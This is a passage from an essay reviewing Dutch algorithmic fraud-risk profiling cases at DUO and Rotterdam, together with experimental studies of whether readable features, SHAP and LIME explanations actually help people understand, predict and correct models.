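The researchers examined the 214,599 grant recipients of 2014 for whom the profile had produced a risk score. Their software starts with all the students in one cluster and keeps splitting the cluster in which the high-risk label varies most. They gave it the three criteria and the label, but no data on migration background. They then estimated each cluster's migration background from figures supplied by Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office.

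| Typical students in the cluster | Number | High risk | Non-European background (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At university, living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Often in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More often vocational, living closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

If background made no difference to the label within each cluster, these figures mean that the profile rated about 28% of students with a non-European background as high risk, compared with 18% of the others. The real gap could be larger, because the criteria also vary within each cluster.

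The clustering added little that a careful reader couldn't have found, since the profile was built to give high scores to the vocational students living near their parents who formed the high-risk cluster. The new information came from the statistics office. The profile used four types of education, five age groups and eight distances, so there were only 160 possible combinations, and everyone with the same combination got the same score. A count of students by background in each combination is therefore enough to calculate exactly how often the profile rated each group as high risk, without individual records. A model with hundreds of inputs would have far too many combinations to count.

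Checking the criteria one at a time would have been misleading about age. Students with a non-European background were heavily overrepresented among 15- to 18-year-olds who lived within a kilometre of their parents, a combination the profile treated as high risk. The age criterion alone seems to favour students with a non-European background, because it gave more points to younger students, and students with a non-European background were more common among those aged 23 and over.

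These counts still don't show how often the profile was right. DUO had checked outcomes for only 3,179 students, so Holstege and colleagues compared how often students in each group were rated high risk, not how often they were rated high risk by mistake. European law allows a rule that disadvantages one group if it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Holstege and colleagues note that DUO's profile lacked a justification.

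The profile was also only part of the problem. *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (Erasmus Magazine, 2023) describes a survey in which 32 lawyers reported on 376 court cases about the grant, and 367 of the students (98%) had a migrant background. People who go to court aren't a random sample, and the lawyers judged their clients' backgrounds themselves, but 98% is so far above the 41% in the highest-risk cluster that the three criteria alone can hardly account for it. *Compensation call after students with 'non-Dutch' names targeted* (Times Higher Education) reports that the education ministry admitted students with non-Dutch-sounding surnames, and those in neighbourhoods with many migrants, were more likely to get home visits. Neither surname nor neighbourhood was in the profile, so someone who read only the profile would have missed what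 happened after it produced a score.

The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, halted the algorithm and commissioned an investigation by the accountancy firm PwC, which found indirect discrimination. When the figures from Statistics Netherlands arrived, he told parliament that the bias seemed "even more pronounced than we thought" (Erasmus Magazine, *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought*, 2024). The government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

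### Rotterdam's open use of language

Rotterdam's model was much harder to read. From 2017 to 2021, the city used it to rank people already receiving welfare and investigated the roughly 1,000 people with the highest scores each year. In an earlier investigation, Lighthouse Reports obtained the version from 2020 and 2021, which combined 500 decision trees with up to nine questions each, too many for anyone to follow by hand.

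The model's list of 315 inputs was alarming. It included age, gender, caseworkers' comments on people's appearance, and about 20 variables on language, such as whether someone had met the Dutch language requirement. Members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, had already asked in the 2020–21 session whether variables such as low literacy could indirectly bring in ethnic background. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue that people could have identified the model's biases before the city used it by scrutinising its categories and their history.

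The list of inputs alone was reason enough to question the model's use of language skills, but it doesn't show how much each input mattered or in which direction. To measure the effect of language, the journalists made two copies of the training data, one in which everyone had poor Dutch and one in which everyone had good Dutch, and left the rest of each record unchanged. The model flagged 2.22 times as many people in the copy with poor Dutch. Lighthouse Reports calls this a test of controlled statistical parity, which requires that people who differ only in the characteristic being tested be equally likely to be flagged.

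The same test can give a different result from comparing group averages. Women's average risk score was about 0.01 higher than men's, but when the journalists changed only the recorded gender, being a woman raised the score by almost 0.02. The gap in averages was about half as large because other characteristics that raised scores were more common among men.

Changing one input at a time also misses proxies elsewhere in the record. The model's inputs included caseworkers' judgements of how long people would take to find a job, and caseworkers often expected it to take a long time for people who hadn't passed the language requirement. Deleting the language variables would have left those judgements in the model. Rotterdam changed its selection of variables four times before it stopped using the model in 2021, and later accepted that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant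 background.

Experts who read a list of inputs don't always agree, either. In Algorithm Audit's *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, advice on rechecking people who receive welfare, a committee lists age among the variables cities may use, though it tells them to weigh each case. Amsterdam's Participation Council had called the use of age discriminatory. The committee also considers methods like Rotterdam's too complex to explain, so Smart Check would have done better on explainability. But Smart Check's readable curves gave less warning than Rotterdam's list of inputs, because Amsterdam had already removed the features anyone would have recognised as suspicious.

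The Rotterdam tests all measured who the model flagged. The city withheld the record of who had broken the rules, so Lighthouse Reports couldn't calculate how often the model wrongly flagged women or people with poor Dutch. The model might have been equally accurate for every group, or much worse for some. Its training data included only 52 recipients under 27, although age was its most important input and being young raised the score.

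Rotterdam had investigated some recipients at random, which produced data that would have helped in Amsterdam. It found violations, deliberate or not, in about 21% of these recipients, compared with around half of the people in the training data. If the random cases were broken down by gender and language, someone could compare the model's mistakes between groups without relying on earlier decisions about whom to suspect.

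## Whether readable features give people a true understanding

Amsterdam's Smart Check and DUO's risk profile used features that anyone could understand, yet people who read them didn't learn how the two systems treated different groups. Researchers have also run controlled studies of what readers learn. Some change the form of one feature and measure how the explanation of a prediction changes. Others show people a model or an explanation and test what they can do with it.

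### What SHAP and LIME measure

SHAP's rule for two features, given earlier, is a special case. With n features, the attribution to feature i is

Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)].

As before, v is the expected output when someone knows only certain features. The sum runs over every set S of features other than i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which the features in S come first and feature i comes next. The attribution is therefore what feature i adds when the features become known one at a time, averaged over all orders. With three features, what i adds has a weight of 1/3 when i comes first, 1/3 when it comes last, and 1/6 when it comes second after a particular feature.

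Twelve features form 4,096 sets, so KernelSHAP, a common version of SHAP, works from a sample of them, as Patel (2026) explains in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*. KernelSHAP fills in the unknown features with values from other people in the data, which can produce impossible records, such as a 17-year-old with a doctorate. LIME fits a linear model to thousands of altered copies of a record and gives more weight to the copies closest to the original.

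SHAP and LIME measure different things. Suppose a model adds one percentage point to the predicted chance of a high income for every year of age, and the average age is 39. SHAP attributes +21 points to age for someone aged 60, but zero for someone aged 39, whose age doesn't move the prediction away from the average. LIME gives both people the same slope of one point per year. A reader who saw only the 39-year-old's SHAP explanation might wrongly conclude that the model ignores age.

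### Changing how age and race are recorded

Hwang and colleagues, whose example of one person's age falling from first to fifth place came up earlier, used 2018 American census survey data from Virginia. They used one dataset with eight features on 46,144 people to predict who earned more than $50,000, and another with 16 features on 25,524 people to predict who had public health insurance. The models were XGBoost classifiers, which combine many decision trees.

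In most of the experiments on age, the researchers grouped ages into bins, trained a new model on the binned data and explained that model's predictions. The fewer the bins, the smaller age's average attribution. Among people for whom age had been the most important feature, it often dropped three to five places in the ranking. The effect also varied between age groups, so binning changed some people's explanations much more than others'.

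One 22-year-old in the insurance data shows why this happens. An age of 22 is unusually low, so it moves the prediction far from the average. When the age is replaced with a range that many other people share, the value is no longer unusual, and in this case its attribution almost disappeared.

The attribution for race changed even more, and could fall close to zero when White people were merged into one category with either Black or Asian people. If a developer retrains the model on merged categories, a low attribution may be correct, because the new model can't distinguish the people in the merged group. But a reader could mistake the low attribution for a finding about incomes or insurance, when it partly reflects how the developer defined the categories. Other features may also still carry the information that the merger removed. Hwang and colleagues warn that a company could exploit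 this sensitivity to make a protected attribute look unimportant.

### Comparing the change with chance

SHAP and LIME usually rely on random samples, so running either method twice on the same prediction gives slightly different numbers. Patel first measured this variation, then asked whether binning changed the explanations more than rerunning did.

The test used 120 people's records from the 1994 US census and a random forest of 200 trees that predicted who earned more than $50,000. Patel trained the forest once and never changed it. Before giving it each record, Patel replaced the person's age with the midpoint of one of three, five or ten bins, which either were equal in width or contained roughly equal numbers of people. The middle columns below give the typical change in age's attribution divided by the typical difference between two runs on unchanged data.

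| Age bins | SHAP | LIME | People whose predicted class changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 | 5.8% |
| 5 of equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 | 1.7% |
| 10 of equal width | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% |
| 3 of equal size | 17.0 | 1.2 | 1.7% |
| 5 of equal size | 9.9 | 1.0 | 3.3% |
| 10 of equal size | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% |

SHAP's attribution to age changed by more than its random variation in all six cases. LIME's did so in two, or in only one on a scale that allows direct comparison between the methods. The ratio of 59 is large mainly because SHAP varied so little between runs. The typical change behind that ratio was about two percentage points of predicted probability, and only 0.1 points with ten bins of equal size.

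On the comparable scale, LIME's results varied about five times as much between runs as SHAP's did, so its low ratios don't make it the more reliable method. Someone comparing two LIME explanations usually couldn't have told an effect of binning from chance.

Binning hardly changed the order of the features. For the typical person, the three most important features stayed the same in every case, and the correlation between the rankings before and after binning was at least 0.979. Age moved more, shifting by at least one place in 80% of people's SHAP explanations with three bins of equal width.

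Some of the change in SHAP's numbers was correct, because binning changed the forest's input. With three bins of equal width, every age below about 41.3 is replaced by 29.2. Suppose the earlier model still adds one point per year of age, and the average age is still 39 after binning. Before binning, a 41-year-old's age had an attribution of +2 points. After binning, the same model receives 29.2 instead of 41, so its prediction falls by about 12 points and the attribution becomes about −10.

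Patel proves that, for KernelSHAP, binning age in front of a fixed model gives exactly the same attributions as explaining the original model for a person with the replacement age, compared with other people who also have replacement ages. LIME works differently because the ages in its altered copies are not binned. The binned model's output rises in steps, and a straight line fitted through the steps can have nearly the same slope as it did before binning. This may be why LIME responded less, though Patel couldn't rule out other explanations.

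The rankings barely moved in Patel's study, but age moved by as many as 20 places in the earlier study by Hwang and colleagues. Three differences in method could explain this. Hwang and colleagues reported the most extreme cases, whereas Patel's main figures describe the typical person. Hwang's team also gave every category its own yes/no column, which is presumably how a feature could move 20 places in a dataset with eight features, while Patel's explanations had only 12 lines. Finally, Hwang's team retrained the model in most of their tests. When Patel trained a second forest on binned ages, the attributions changed about twice as much as with the fixed forest.

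The results are therefore compatible. The way age is binned usually doesn't change which few features mattered most, at least for this dataset and model, but it can change how much age appears to have mattered, so readers who want to know that also need to know how the developer prepared it. Checking the model's accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because the AUC in Patel's tests never fell below 0.910, from 0.914 originally.

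### Predicting what a model will do

None of this shows whether people understand the models they read. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this with a model that predicts the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

A person can understand what each number in the formula does. She can understand how the model behaves, for example that it will price a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms at about $1.5 million. Or she can understand apartments well enough to know that this price is far too high. Readable features might help with any one of these kinds of understanding and not with the others.

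The researchers ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 people recruited online. The first had 1,250 participants. One group saw the formula above, and another saw a formula with eight features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Two more groups had the same models but couldn't see the formulas, and a fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and the two models' rounded predictions were the same for nearly all the apartments. After ten practice apartments, the participants with a model guessed what it would predict for each of 12 new ones, saw the prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

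The people who could see the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, and those who could see the eight-feature formula were the worst, behind even the people who had no formula. Both formulas are linear and all the features have plain names, so both models are readable by the usual definitions. But the longer formula subtracts money for each additional room, to make up for the overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms, and the researchers suspect that this confused people.

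More recent studies also find that people struggle with models that experts call interpretable. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested 25 people on a model of bicycle rentals. The model was additive, with extra terms for pairs of features, like the one Caruana and colleagues fitted to the pneumonia data. A heatmap displayed each pair. Participants answered only 34% of the questions correctly, and those who rated themselves as more expert did no better. With a new design, which lets a feature have different curves under different conditions, they answered 54% of questions on real-world tasks correctly, which is still not high for a model designed to be readable. The comparison between the two designs isn't quite fair, because everyone used the new design first and the tasks differed in difficulty.

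People can also predict a model's behaviour without knowing its rule. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people artificial line charts that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. A highlighted stretch of each chart showed what the AI had supposedly used. The charts' subject matter was meaningless, so participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. They practised on 20 charts with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more.

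Some participants saw highlighting that covered exactly the right stretch, while others saw highlighting that overlapped with it by only 85%, 70% or 55%. Accuracy was lower at 70% and 55% than with perfect highlighting, but the result for 85% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlighting, only some people predicted well above chance. Some people whose predictions were accurate still described the wrong pattern when the researchers asked what the AI had used.

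A correct prediction is therefore weak evidence that someone understands the formula. Together, these studies support the claim that showing people a model's formula helps them predict its output when the model has very few features and those features are familiar. They don't support extending this claim to every linear or additive model.

### Noticing when a model is wrong

In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first experiment, people estimated the prices of ordinary apartments better with a model than without one, but they would have done better still by copying its predictions. How closely they followed the model did not differ significantly between those who could see a two-feature formula and those who used an eight-feature model whose workings were hidden.

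The apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms tested whether people would correct a bad price from the model, since no real buyer would value a third bathroom there at $350,000. People who could see the model's formula corrected its price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's price.

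The researchers thought the formula might distract people from the apartment's odd layout. Another possibility was anchoring, since people who had just guessed the model's high price correctly might stay close to it. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they knew there would be a model, and the difference between visible and hidden formulas disappeared. In the fourth, 800 people never had to guess the model's prediction, and the difference came back, so this kind of anchoring can't be the whole explanation. Some of them also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those people corrected the price more, and the difference between visible and hidden formulas was no longer significant among them.

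This is strong evidence that a clear formula doesn't automatically help people catch mistakes, because the samples were large and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. But the participants were ordinary people paid a few dollars to price apartments, and a trained screener or loan officer might do better.

The researchers' work also shows how a formula can help. They designed the trap after seeing from the coefficients that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. With a black box, they would have had to find such a case by testing. Reading a formula seems more useful for finding cases where it will fail than for working through one apartment after another.

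A formula can also change people's own judgments. In a pilot for the third experiment, people who had seen the two-feature formula in earlier examples gave estimates closer to the model's, even before they saw its prediction. They had apparently begun to value apartments by bathrooms and square feet. This helps if the model is right, but it makes people a less independent check on it.

### What data scientists missed in the features

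Experts have trouble too. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company as they examined a model of incomes, again built from the 1994 census data. Six had an additive model, and five had SHAP explanations of an ensemble of decision trees. The researchers had planted problems in the features and asked a question about each problem.

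| Problem in the features | Data scientists who noticed |
|---|---|
| Age replaced with 38, the average, for a tenth of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Weekly hours cut arbitrarily at 30, 60 and 90 | 3 of 11 |
| Education included twice in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Federal employees split among three names for the same category | 1 of 11 |

The researchers counted any expression of confusion or suspicion as noticing, so these numbers are on the high side. Yet participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. The false ages produced an obvious spike at 38. One participant remarked on it and wasn't sure of the reason, but decided that it "makes sense" because the explanation clearly showed it.

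These mistakes concern the data behind the features. The participants could correctly see that the model gave people aged 38 a higher chance of a high income. To find the error, they had to doubt that being 38 could have this effect and ask how someone had filled in the ages. A chart of the model could lead them to ask this, but they couldn't find the answer in it. The same applies to the pneumonia patients' heart rates, most of which were coded as zero in the dataset. The data scientists did better on a question that relied on general knowledge. Of the 11, 10 doubted that a model trained on data from 1994 would work today.

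Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Those who used the additive model read the charts more accurately than those who used SHAP, which supports the case for readable models. But few people in either group knew what the charts measured. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the score meant in an explanation of a single prediction, and only 1.9% could for the chart of a single feature. Many thought the score was the model's prediction or the person's actual income class.

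For about half the participants, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. This made people less confident that the model was reasonable, which suggests that they compared the names with what they knew about incomes. However, it didn't significantly change how ready they thought the model was for use, and few explicitly mentioned being suspicious. Overall, about two thirds considered the model ready.

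People had some sense of how well they understood. In the survey, those who felt more confident about the charts tended to read them more accurately, with a correlation of 0.49. But in Baer and colleagues' experiment, people's ratings matched their accuracy only when the highlighting was perfect. People who receive an explanation usually can't check whether it is correct, so they can't tell whether their confidence is a good guide.

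### When the expected features are on the list

A list of features can also lead people to trust a model they would otherwise reject. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, asked 41 law students whether they would trust a model for bail decisions enough to use it. The model used race and gender, which the students had said it shouldn't use.

| What the students saw | Share who trusted the model |
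|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender and the features they expected | 10% |
| An explanation with none of these | 70% |
| An explanation with the features they expected but not race or gender | 88% |

Each student saw only one version, so each row has about ten students and the exact percentages are uncertain. But the difference between roughly 10% and 70% or more is too large to plausibly be chance. The students' written reasons were also mostly about whether race and gender appeared.

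The students knew which features a bail model should avoid, looked for them and gave a sensible answer based on what they saw. When they saw the model itself, almost all of them rejected it. This is good evidence for Rudin's view that people should have the actual model rather than a separate explanation of it.

The experiment also suggests a weakness in judging a model by its list of features. People who trust a model because it leaves out race and gender may equally trust a readable model that leaves out both but recovers them from other features. The experiment didn't test this, but Amsterdam's model had the kind of feature list that would reassure such people.

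### Choosing features that people say they understand

The apartment study changed the number of features and the census study corrupted some of them, but neither tested the advice to choose features that users find understandable. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*. They knew of no earlier study that had used people's ratings of features to choose a model's inputs.

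Researchers used 19 features to predict which customers would leave a telephone company and 24 medical measurements to predict who smokes. People recruited online rated how well they understood each feature. For each dataset, the researchers then trained one random forest on the five most informative features and another on the five that people understood best from a longer list of informative ones. Software turned SHAP's attributions into sentences stating, for instance, that a value above the average supported the prediction.

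A new group of participants judged the sentences. When people rated the explanations separately, those with more understandable features scored higher on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. When people had to pick the more understandable of two explanations shown side by side, they chose the version with understandable features more often than chance. The models lost little accuracy. *Improving Explanations* (2026), an earlier paper by the same team, reported that developers could keep accuracy high while taking understandability into account.

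This partly supports Zytek and colleagues, because choosing features that people understand can improve explanations with only a small drawback. But the evidence shows only which explanation people prefer. Participants didn't have to predict what the model would do for another customer or spot a mistake. The two versions also explained different models, so a more understandable explanation of the second forest doesn't make the first one any easier to understand.

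Asking people how well they understand an explanation has the same limit. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, people reported understanding feature-based explanations better than counterfactual ones, which describe what would have to change for a different decision. They reported about the same understanding of the loan information itself whichever explanation they saw.

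A stronger test would combine the two designs. Participants would see the model's formula with either understandable or merely informative features, then predict the model's output and correct it where it was badly wrong. If understandable features helped people only to predict the output, they would make the model easier to follow without helping people judge it.
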